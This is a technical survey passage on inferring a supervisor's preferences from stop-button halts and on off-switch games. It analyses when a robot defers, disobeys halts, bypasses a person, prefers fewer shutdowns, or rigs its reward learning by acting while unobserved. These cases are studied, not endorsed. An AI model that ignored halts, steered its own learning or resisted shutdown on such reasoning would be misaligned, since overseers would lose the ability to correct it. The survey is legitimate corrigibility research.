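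| Assumed β | Belief in "severe" after the mistaken halt | Next approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | Tries to cross |
| 1 | 0.45 | Tries to cross |
| 5 | 0.9996 | Stands still |

The robot that assumes β = 5 stops approaching the rug, so it never gets the silences that would correct its belief. If "severe" is true, the supervisor's β is 5, and the robot assumes 0.2, it needs six halts before it gives up crossing, when one should have been enough. The rug is still safe, because the supervisor almost never fails to press the button.

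Scaling β has the same effect as scaling the rewards, so a robot that assumes the wrong β also infers rewards of the wrong size, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for demonstrations. If the supervisor's β is 0.2 and the robot assumes 1, it infers rewards a fifth of their true size. This doesn't matter when every reward shrinks by the same factor, because the best trajectory stays the same.

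Assuming the wrong β does matter when the robot already knows some of the rewards. Suppose the robot knows that the delivery is worth 3 and learns the rug's cost from a long record of halts, with no limit on what that cost might be. The true cost is 5 and the supervisor's β is 0.2. A robot that assumes β = 1 will conclude that crossing is worth −0.4 instead of −2, so the rug's cost must be 3.4. It will then cross to deliver a parcel worth 4, even though the true value of doing so is −1.

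Setting β̂ too low can cause errors here too. Suppose the rug's cost is 1, the supervisor's β is 1, and the robot assumes 0.2. She lets the robot cross so consistently that it estimates the value of crossing at 10. Since the delivery accounts for only 3, the robot infers that driving over the rug is itself worth 7. A low β̂ keeps the robot from overreacting to a single mistaken press, but the designer still has to exclude absurd rewards in the prior.

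### Fitting β to a biased supervisor

β describes random mistakes, but Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether fitting it helps when the mistakes are systematic. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid with squares of four colours and a goal in one corner. The robot considered 1,000 ways in which a person might value the colours. One version of the robot assumed β = 1, another used the fitted β, and a third knew the person's exact bias. The score was regret, scaled so that 0 means the robot did as well as if it knew the true reward and 1 means it did no better than acting at random.

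With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for people with myopia or extremal bias, but not for optimists or pessimists. When a person had both myopia and extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with the exact model of the bias. The margins of error were about 0.1, so the last two results can't be distinguished.

The researchers looked into why optimism was harder. For a myopic person, the best-fitting β was nearly the same whatever she valued, so a β measured with one reward also suited others. For an optimistic person, it varied much more between rewards. With strong optimism or pessimism, the Boltzmann model couldn't reproduce the behaviour well with any of the sampled reward functions. A close fit didn't guarantee success either. The model closely reproduced the behaviour of a person with extreme myopia (γ = 0.1), but it did so about equally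 well with every reward function, so the robot couldn't identify the right one.

The evidence for halts is thin. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated myopic halts, fitting β gave a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. They did not test optimistic halts, and their study with seven people collected no halts. The good results for fitting β to halts therefore come from simulated people whose errors were random.

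The rug example suggests why fitting β may do little for a short-sighted supervisor. She halts the robot 99% of the time under "severe" and 73% under "mild". If the designer calibrates only with "severe" as the known reward, she appears to have a β of 2.5. If the designer uses only "mild", she is usually wrong, and the best β is 0. An equal mixture of the two gives 0.27.

Suppose "mild" is true and she halts the robot on seven of ten passes, as before. With β̂ = 0.27, the robot's odds in favour of "severe" are about 9 to 1, instead of the 3,000 to 1 it reached with β = 1. Fitting β has made the robot less confident in the wrong answer, but further passes will make it confident again.

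The designer could learn more from the same calibration by recording a separate halt rate for each known reward. Suppose the supervisor halts ten of ten approaches under "severe" and seven of ten under "mild". Adding one imaginary halt and one imaginary silence to each count, so that no probability is zero, gives halt rates of 0.92 and 0.67. A halt then raises the robot's belief in "severe" to 0.58, which is almost exactly right. A silence lowers it to 0.20, but the correct figure is 0.02. The estimate is too high because ten approaches are too few to show how rarely she would stay silent under "severe".

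This method doesn't require a theory of her bias, but the rates hold only for this rug and this parcel. To apply what it has learned to another room, the robot needs a model of why she presses the button.

### Putting the bias in the model

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer a person's biases and preferences together. Each hypothesis in their model specifies what the person values, what she believes, how random her choices are and how she discounts the future. The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is her discount rate. This can make her change her mind as a temptation gets close. A "naive" person doesn't foresee the change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

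In the main example, someone walks through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. On one walk she takes the shortest path towards the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. On another she takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. She eats doughnuts on two of the three walks. Under a model without hyperbolic discounting, the inference is that she prefers doughnuts and that the detour was a random mistake. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because a preference for the café combined with temptation explains all three walks.

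Evans and colleagues then showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café. The researchers take this as support for the model, but with so few people, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split. Agreement with onlookers also doesn't prove the inference is right. A separate experiment is more persuasive. Its 120 participants knew from earlier walks that the person liked the café, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her route.

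The same method works on halts. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the supervisor is short-sighted, and it gives all four combinations of sight and cost the same prior probability. It assumes β = 1, and the supervisor halts it on seven of ten passes.

| Hypothesis | Halt rate | Probability after the ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead, "severe" | 0.881 | 0.24 |
| Looks ahead, "mild" | 0.119 | Below 0.001 |
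| Short-sighted, "severe" | 0.993 | Below 0.001 |
| Short-sighted, "mild" | 0.731 | 0.76 |

The robot now favours "mild" without anyone having told it that she is short-sighted.

A designer can also choose situations that make the supervisor's preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing how things will turn out, as a supervisor with a stop button does. It finds that preferences are easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain, and that, under certain conditions, a learner can identify them exactly even if the person decides imperfectly.

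To see how uncertainty can help, suppose the robot has a chance p of damaging the rug on the way to a delivery worth 3. A flawless supervisor halts it when p times the damage exceeds 3. If p is always 0 or 1, the robot can learn from her halts only whether the damage is worse than 3. If p varies and she starts halting at p = 0.6, the damage must be 5, and if she starts at 0.375, it must be 8. This works only if the robot knows what she thinks p is. If she underestimates p and the robot uses the true value, it will underestimate the damage.

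Chan and colleagues found that a known bias can also help with learning the reward function. In one example, an optimist goes for the larger of two rewards near a hole, while a rational person avoids both, so we can learn which reward is larger only by watching the optimist.

### Learning the bias from data

An explicit model of a bias can be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses it because they underestimated the work. A robot that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

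They therefore tried to learn the person's planning method from data. A neural network took a map and a reward function and predicted what the person would do. They trained the network in two ways. In the first, they used 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, which used no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a flawless planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

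They tested both on 12 simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. One planned perfectly, five had a consistent bias, and the other six were copies of these who also made random errors. The table gives the share of the available reward that the robot could earn by acting on what it had inferred. The last two columns average the results within each group.

| How the robot modelled the person | All 12 people | Consistent bias (5) | Random errors (6) |
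|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a flawless planner | 67% | 86% | 47% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann-rational planner | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| Network that started from flawless planning and adapted | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner with no bias | 72% | 95% | 48% |

On average, learning the person's planning method worked better than assuming one. But neural networks only approximate planning, which loses some reward. When the person was flawless, the exact planner earned 98% of the reward and the learned ones about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this conclusion for people who err consistently, because the exact planner did better with them even though it ignored their bias. The learned planners did far better with people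 who also make random errors, as real supervisors do.

The method also needs a lot of data. Each of the 8,000 examples was a complete policy, which specified what the person would do from every square of a grid, whereas a halt is a single yes-or-no answer. To get enough data from halts, a designer would have to pool them from many supervisors and assume that the supervisors share a bias. Shah and colleagues already make a strong assumption of this kind, that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

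In one variation, when the network had no known rewards and didn't start from flawless planning, the robot earned less than 3% of the available reward.

### The limits of behaviour as evidence

That failure occurs because, in general, we can't separate what a person wants from how she errs using her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use "planner" for the process, including all her biases, that turns her reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

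Suppose the robot sees a supervisor halt it on 88% of its approaches to the rug. It could be watching either of these people:

| Supervisor | How she values letting the robot carry on | Halt rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful, mild cost | 3 − 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −2 | 88% |
| Calm, severe cost | 3 − 5 = −2 | 88% |

The fearful supervisor wrongly believes crossing the rug carries a 40% chance of an accident that would reduce the reward by 10. The robot should cross if she is watching, because crossing is actually worth 2, but it should stay off the rug if the calm supervisor is watching. As with the pessimist and the short-sighted supervisor, more halts at the rug won't help the robot tell the two apart.

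Watching her in other situations may rule out these particular hypotheses, but it can't rule out every alternative, because a planner can ignore the reward function and list what she does in each situation. Such a planner fits her behavior equally well whatever reward function it is paired with.

A natural reply is that the robot should prefer simple explanations, and a planner that lists everything the supervisor does seems anything but simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour must contain at least enough information to generate it. Three absurd explanations add almost nothing to this minimum:

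- She wants nothing, and presses the button out of habit.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always chooses what she hates most.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to describe her fears, how strong they are and when they affect her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, and their results assume a programming language that can express basic operations briefly.

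Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and assume that the supervisor tends to choose the worse option, we predict the same behaviour with a program of about the same length. In the rug example, the supervisor would gain 2 from each crossing but halt 88% of them because she tends to choose the worse option. A robot that accepted this explanation would treat each halt as evidence that she wanted it to cross.

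The designer therefore has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, one that cannot be inferred from any amount of behaviour. Shah and colleagues make such an assumption when they initialise the network to plan flawlessly. In the rug example, the designer might assume that the supervisor halts the robot more often when halting is better, or that nobody wants an accident.

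Despite the theorem, a robot can choose correctly among a few plausible explanations, as it did with the four combinations of sight and cost. But even a small set can contain explanations that predict the same halts. In that example, the robot knew that β was 1. If β might also be 0.5, the robot would have to consider a supervisor with β = 0.5 who looks ahead and faces a severe cost. That supervisor halts the robot 73.1% of the time, exactly as often as a short-sighted one with β = 1 and a mild cost, so the robot could not tell them apart even after watching a thousand passes.

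### Which modelling errors are harmless

Since every model of a supervisor is wrong in some way, a designer needs to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this question for learning from demonstrations. They assume the robot has seen enough of the person's behaviour to know it exactly, so only a wrong model can mislead it.

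A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong β will still rank every policy correctly, but any other error in that model can make the ranking wrong. If the robot only has to find the best policies, the person's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as she takes the best actions most often. A robot that assumes she never makes mistakes can't tolerate any mistakes from her.

Similarly, in the rug example, a robot that ignores the supervisor's bias still learns the true reward function if she makes the better choice more than half the time.

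Skalse and Abate also prove that the standard models can't guarantee the right policies if the robot uses the wrong discount factor or misjudges what the person thinks her actions will lead to. The first error corresponds to myopia in the supervisor, and the second to optimism. Discounting is a problem because a person's behaviour doesn't reveal rewards that cancel out for her. For example, suppose that entering the lobby earns a reward of 5 and leaving it on the next step brings a penalty of 10. Someone with γ = 0.5 counts the later penalty as 5, so the two cancel and she behaves as if neither existed. A robot that plans with γ = 0.99 counts the penalty as 9.9, so it would lose 4.9 by going through the lobby and will avoid it.

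The robot can't learn from her behaviour whether this pair of rewards exists, even if it knows that her γ is 0.5. The designer can solve this by excluding such pairs from the candidates. The rug example does so by allowing only two values for one cost, so a robot with the right model of the short-sighted supervisor could recover the true reward there.

The 2022 paper treats any difference in the best policies as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the size of the error, using a distance that is zero when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Comparing reward values directly would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes no decisions, and two nearly equal reward functions can rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate conclude that a very mild error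 in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a milder conclusion by making a stronger assumption, that a reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour. Under this assumption, a robot that learns from her will do about as well as she does, even in a new environment. Her own mistakes cause the remaining error, which no number of demonstrations can remove. A slightly mistaken supervisor might fit this assumption, but the short-sighted one doesn't, because the reward function that best explains her halts gives the delivery no value.

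### Checking a model of the supervisor

Halts can't prove that a model of the supervisor is right, but the designer can collect other evidence that may show it is wrong.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Show her the full planned outcome before asking | False hopes or fears about what the robot will do | Myopia, if she still ignores the later part |
| Log when she is watching | Silences that don't indicate approval | Poor judgement while she is watching |
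| Replay episodes for a second judgement | Accidental, late or unrelated presses | A bias that affects both judgements |
| Ask for comparisons as well | A bias that affects only her halts | Which of the two signals is wrong |
| Predict halts that the robot hasn't learned from | A model that doesn't fit her behaviour | A wrong reward and a wrong bias that predict the same halts |

Showing the supervisor the outcome is most useful if the designer measures how her halts change. Under "severe", the optimist who expects the robot to swerve half the time halts it on 38% of approaches, and her rate should rise to 88% if a display shows her that the robot will drive straight across. Under "mild", it should rise only from 8% to 12%. The display has to include the route's consequences because, as in the Elfie study, showing the route alone isn't enough.

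A log of her attention lets the robot ignore silences from when she was away, but the log may be imperfect. Suppose it records only that she was at her desk, and she looks up for 80% of approaches. A silence should then lower the robot's belief in "severe" from 0.5 to 0.25, not to 0.119.

For the replay, the designer shows the supervisor recorded episodes on another day and asks whether she would stop the robot. A halted episode has no ending, so the designer has to simulate what the robot would have done next. The sample should also include episodes she let pass, because replaying only the halted ones would reveal presses she regrets but not the times she should have pressed the button and didn't.

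Comparisons can expose a bias quickly. After ten passes with the short-sighted supervisor, a robot that assumes she looks ahead is almost certain of "severe". It therefore predicts an 88% chance that she will prefer a recording of the robot standing still to one of a full crossing. If the recording makes her take the delivery into account and "mild" is true, she will choose the crossing 88% of the time, and a handful of answers will reveal the conflict. But if she is just as short-sighted about the recording, her comparisons will match her halts, and both will wrongly support "severe".

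The last check is to fit the model to some of the halts and see whether it predicts the rest. The same robot's model would predict about 88 halts in the next 100 approaches, but the supervisor would make about 73, a gap too large to blame on chance. If the designer then lowered β to 0.5, the model would predict 73 halts and pass the check while still being wrong about the rug.

It is therefore better to hold out a different kind of situation rather than a random sample of the same one. If the next parcel is the urgent medicine worth 10, a supervisor who looks ahead, faces a severe cost and has a β of 0.5 would halt the robot 8% of the time. The short-sighted supervisor still ignores the delivery and would halt it 73% of the time, so observing a few of the robot's approaches would be enough to tell the two apart.

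A method can predict behavior well in new situations and still infer a bad reward function. Shah and colleagues tested how well each method predicted the flawless person's moves after they rearranged the walls of the grid. The network that was given no known rewards and did not start from flawless planning predicted 72% of the moves, more than any other method, but the reward it had inferred was nearly worthless. The exact planner predicted only 26%, partly because several moves were often equally good, yet its inferred reward earned 98% of what was available.

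## When an agent that learns from halts stops obeying them

If a robot treats a halt only as evidence, enough contrary evidence can outweigh it. Suppose the supervisor lets the robot cross the rug twice, then presses the button at the edge on the third trip. Because she didn't press it on the first two trips, the robot's belief in "severe" fell from 0.5 to 0.018, and the halt raises it only to 0.119. The robot still estimates the value of crossing at about 1.52, compared with 0 for standing still. If it acts only on its beliefs, it will treat the press as a probable mistake and prefer to continue.

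### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse the slightly earlier decision of whether the robot gives the supervisor a chance to stop it. The robot has a plan worth U to her. She knows U, the robot has only a probability distribution over it, and both want whatever is best for her. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the plan and waiting for her to either halt the robot or let it go ahead.

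| Robot's move | Payoff if she would halt it | Payoff if she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Deferring differs from acting only when she halts the robot, and it differs from switching off only when she doesn't. So

value of deferring − value of acting = −P(halt) · E[U | halt],

value of deferring − value of switching off = P(silence) · E[U | silence].

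The smaller of these two differences is Δ, the robot's incentive to defer. It is positive only if the robot would judge the plan bad after a halt and good without one. If the robot would still think the plan worthwhile after a halt, it expects to do worse by deferring than by acting.

A flawless supervisor halts the robot exactly when U is negative. E[U | halt] is then negative and E[U | silence] is not, so neither difference can fall below zero. This gives the main theorem, that an uncertain robot loses nothing by deferring to a flawless supervisor and gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. The result holds even for a robot that is 99% sure its plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the rule that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

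Their corollary concerns a robot that is certain of U. The robot has nothing to learn from the supervisor, so her choice can only match what it would have done anyway or make the outcome worse. Deferring is therefore optimal only if she never makes a mistake. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the toddler's reach.

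### The threshold at the edge of the rug

Let p be the robot's belief in "severe". Crossing without waiting is worth −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p. If the robot defers to a supervisor with β = 1, she lets it cross 11.9% of the time under "severe" and 88.1% of the time under "mild", so deferring is worth

0.881 × 2 × (1 − p) − 0.119 × 2 × p ≈ 1.76 − 2p.

Deferring is worth more than the 2 − 4p from crossing at once only when p exceeds 0.119. One silence lowers p from 0.5 to that threshold, where the two options are worth the same. After a second silence, crossing at once is worth 1.93 and deferring 1.73. These values assume a single approach. If more trips follow, her answer also helps with those, which gives the robot a reason to defer at somewhat lower values of p.

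In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues derive a condition that doesn't depend on the Boltzmann rule. They treat an unreliable person as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, which lets them apply ordinary game theory. The robot then needs five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the supervisor's chance of choosing correctly in each case. Their expected values imply that deferring beats acting when

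P(bad) · P(she halts | bad) · average loss > P(good) · P(she halts | good) · average gain.

The left side is the harm her correct halts prevent, and the right side is the value her mistaken halts destroy. Because the condition has separate error rates for good and bad plans, it also works for the biased supervisors described earlier. The table gives the beliefs at which deferring is the best of the three moves, if the robot's model of her is correct.

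| Supervisor | Deferring is best when the belief in "severe" is |
|---|---|
| Flawless | Anywhere between 0 and 1 |
| β = 1 | Between 0.119 and 0.881 |
| β = 0.2 | Between 0.401 and 0.599 |
| Sees only the next step | Between 0.424 and 0.976 |
| Expects a swerve half the time | Between 0.167 and 0.598 |
| Watches half the time | Between 0.119 and 0.627 |

Below the range, the robot would rather cross without asking. Above it, the robot would rather stay where it is than ask, because she might let it cross by mistake.

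The lower limit is the same for the inattentive supervisor as for the attentive one, but the robot should take longer to reach it because her silences are weaker evidence. After two silences, the robot's belief in "severe" should be 0.26 if she watches half the time and 0.31 if she expects a swerve, and in both cases it should still defer. A robot that models neither bias mistakes her silences for approval, so its belief is already down to 0.018 and it has stopped deferring.

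Even a small doubt about whether she was watching can make deferring the better choice again. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she was away for both earlier crossings, though she is certainly watching now. The correct belief after the two silences is then 0.124 instead of 0.018, just above the threshold.

### How much uncertainty is enough

Two hypotheses give the robot very little room for doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². They show that

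Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the supervisor lets the plan go ahead, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. A correction is a response that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they were random and unrelated to U. If μ and the supervisor's β are both 1, deferring is worth about 0.12 less than acting when the standard deviation is 1, and about 0.21 more when it is 2.

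In the paper's simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have the robot learn its uncertainty from data. The person first sends a message consisting of her choices between pairs of options. The robot estimates her utilities from these choices, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. They object to the earlier game-theoretic version because it models an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility, which is an odd way to model human error. In their own model, people have a limited ability to tell options apart, so they mostly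 make mistakes when two options are nearly equal.

They reach the same main conclusion, that a robot defers to an imperfect person only if it is uncertain about her utilities. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utilities never deferred. Three other robots kept an approximate probability distribution over the utilities, and each deferred in some simulations. The quality of the approximation made little difference.

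The off-switch game also assumes that asking carries no penalty. Benavoli and colleagues show that with any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a flawless supervisor. An uncertain robot defers only when the expected benefit is at least as large as the penalty. If interrupting the supervisor at the rug carries a penalty of 0.1, the threshold rises from 0 to 0.05 for a flawless supervisor and from 0.119 to 0.169 for one with β = 1.

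Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that the supervisor's response is the robot's only source of information about U in their game. If the robot could get the same information another way, it might prefer to do that and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another source as a condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and an informative supervisor. A robot that also learns from demonstrations and comparisons may therefore have less reason to wait for the supervisor.

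### When disobedience helps, and when the model is wrong

Once a robot has asked a person and received an answer, it still has to decide whether to obey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this decision. In its model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot learns from the order before deciding whether to follow it. The paper measures the robot's autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys.

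A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's orders. Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has the right model and acts on everything it has learned, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person is flawless. As the robot learns her preferences, it ends up following only the orders that are best for her. If the person is less reliable, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn enough to do so.

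The third trip across the rug illustrates the theorem. If the robot's model is right, 88% of halts that follow two trips without one are mistakes, and crossing anyway would earn 1.52 on average, compared with 0 for obeying.

But suppose the supervisor halted the robot because its wheels were muddy, and mud makes the crossing as bad as "severe". The wheels were clean on the first two trips, so she was right not to halt it then. A robot whose hypotheses don't include mud still values the crossing at 1.52, when its true value is −2. If the robot had assigned a probability of 0.5 to mud mattering this much, the same halt would have raised that probability to 0.881, and the robot would have valued stopping above crossing.

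Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features of the reward. Robots missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still ended up with the full autonomy advantage. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

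Milli and colleagues also recommend a simpler way of learning, in which the robot adopts the one reward function that makes the orders so far most probable instead of averaging over its beliefs. This robot follows the first order it receives if any reward function could justify that order. Assuming the wrong β doesn't change its actions, because that only rescales the estimated rewards. It can obey despite having a single best estimate because it has already received the order and revised that estimate when it chooses what to do. In the signalling game, a robot with a single best estimate never defers, because it must decide whether to ask before it hears the answer, and its estimate gives it no reason to expect that the answer will change its choice.

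The robot can also use its tendency to follow first orders to test for missing features. It obeys every order for an initial period, such as ten orders, then checks how often it would have followed each one had it been the first. If the rate is well below 100%, some orders made no sense under any reward function the robot could represent, so its features are probably incomplete and it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that until their models are better they should "err on the side of obedience".

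In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) doubts that such tests are enough. Suppose the robot's software can't tell two commands apart and records both "stop" and "slow down" as "slow down". The robot will predict the supervisor's orders perfectly during the initial period and pass the test, but later it will slow down when she wants it to stop.

In Carey's main example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function contains a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it and however much it learns about her values. The −50 outcome therefore occurs 5% of the time, which lowers the game's expected value to her by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than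 2, that expected value is negative.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the faulty robot evaluates the command with the same faulty reward function. If a separate mechanism forces the robot to shut down on command, the person can earn 0.9 on average by asking for the safe action, which is worth 1 when the robot works, and shutting the robot down when it doesn't. The theorems about deference still hold, but they assume that the robot's beliefs are right. People want a stop button mostly for when something in the robot is wrong.

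### A supervisor who sees less than the agent

In all of these models, the supervisor can judge the plan at least as well as the robot can. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The robot and the supervisor still want the same outcome, and the supervisor is perfectly rational, but each sees only part of the situation.

In the paper's example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

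| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person must decide based only on her own version. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so she allows it only if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and defers only when the code is for version 2.0, because the person then knows which code she is being asked about. The assistant bypasses her half the time even though it isn't overconfident and she never makes a mistake.

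Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person has all the useful information that the assistant has. If the assistant has all the useful information that the person has, it never needs to defer. The case of a supervisor overseeing a robot at a rug probably falls in between, because she knows what the rug means to her and the robot may know more about the state of its wheels.

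In these intermediate cases, giving the person more information can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers when she sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking under the best joint strategy, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send her messages can have the same effect. If it can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer, but if its set of messages is limited, adding one more can make an assistant that always deferred almost never do so. Giving the person a better display will improve the expected outcome if both sides then play optimally, but it won't necessarily give the assistant more reason to wait for her.

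### Incentives to influence halts

An agent that cares about the consequences of a halt may also care how likely one is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a setting by Elliott Thornley in which an agent can make a press of its shutdown button more likely, make it less likely, or leave the button alone. Thornley shows that, under certain assumptions about its preferences, the agent chooses whichever set of possible outcomes it prefers. For example, a robot that is certain of "mild" expects 1.76 from each approach if the supervisor halts it 12% of the time, and would expect 1.90 if she halted it 5% of the time. It therefore has a reason to prefer fewer halts, whether or not it can influence them.

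Giving the robot a bonus reward for being halted doesn't reliably remove its incentive to disobey. Carey shows that with a large bonus, even a robot with the correct reward function prefers to be halted, so it does no work. A bonus equal to the reward the robot would otherwise have received should make it indifferent, but then a trivial benefit to either option determines its choice.

A robot that is still learning has a second incentive. It may be able to influence which reward function it learns, and some are easier to satisfy than others. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child would get a reward of 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its reward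 function by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so lowers its reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 9 is still more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that rule out such steering. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's expected final reward function is the same whatever policy it follows:

Σ P(h | π) · R̄(h) is the same for every policy π.

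The sum runs over all complete histories h of actions and observations, and R̄(h) is the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the process assigns them after h. The same must hold from any point partway through a history.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

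where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents are sure to agree, because asking either of them only reveals what both think.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The reward function still has a 50% chance of rewarding a white win and a 50% chance of rewarding a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

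Whether learning from halts is riggable depends on the robot's model of its supervisor. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in "severe" and can make its first crossing either while she is watching or while she is out. If she is watching, the belief moves to 0.881 or 0.119 with equal probability, so its average stays at 0.5. If she is out and the robot knows that her silence then carries no information, the belief also stays at 0.5. But if the robot counts every silence as approval, crossing while she is out always lowers the belief to 0.119. The expected belief then depends on when the robot crosses, so the process is riggable.

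The error also changes which trip the robot prefers. It values an unwatched crossing at 1.52 and a trip on which she can stop it at 0.76, judging both by the reward function it will have learned afterwards. A robot that ignores the absence of a halt when she isn't watching values the unwatched crossing at 0 and prefers the trip on which she can stop it.

As a general fix, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the right reward function by what the agent would have learned under some fixed default policy. For halts, the robot could try to infer how the supervisor would have responded if it had driven the usual route at the usual time while she was watching. The robot's actual behavior then can't change the answer. However, the designer has to choose the default well, and the robot has to estimate responses it never received. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify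 while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designer has to settle much in advance.

An uninfluenceable learning process removes the agent's reason to steer what it learns, but it doesn't guarantee obedience. An agent that has become confident of "mild" without steering its learning will still expect to do worse by deferring to a fallible supervisor.

### Obeying every halt or weighing each one

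A designer can respond to these results by having the agent obey every halt and learn from it afterwards, or by having the agent treat the halt as evidence in a well-calibrated model and defer when deferring is better according to that model.

Carey argues for the first. A stop button should work even when the reward function, the prior or the list of possible actions contains serious errors, so it should depend on as little of the system as possible. He proposes a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides everything else when it detects a shutdown command. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, but he leaves open how to achieve this.

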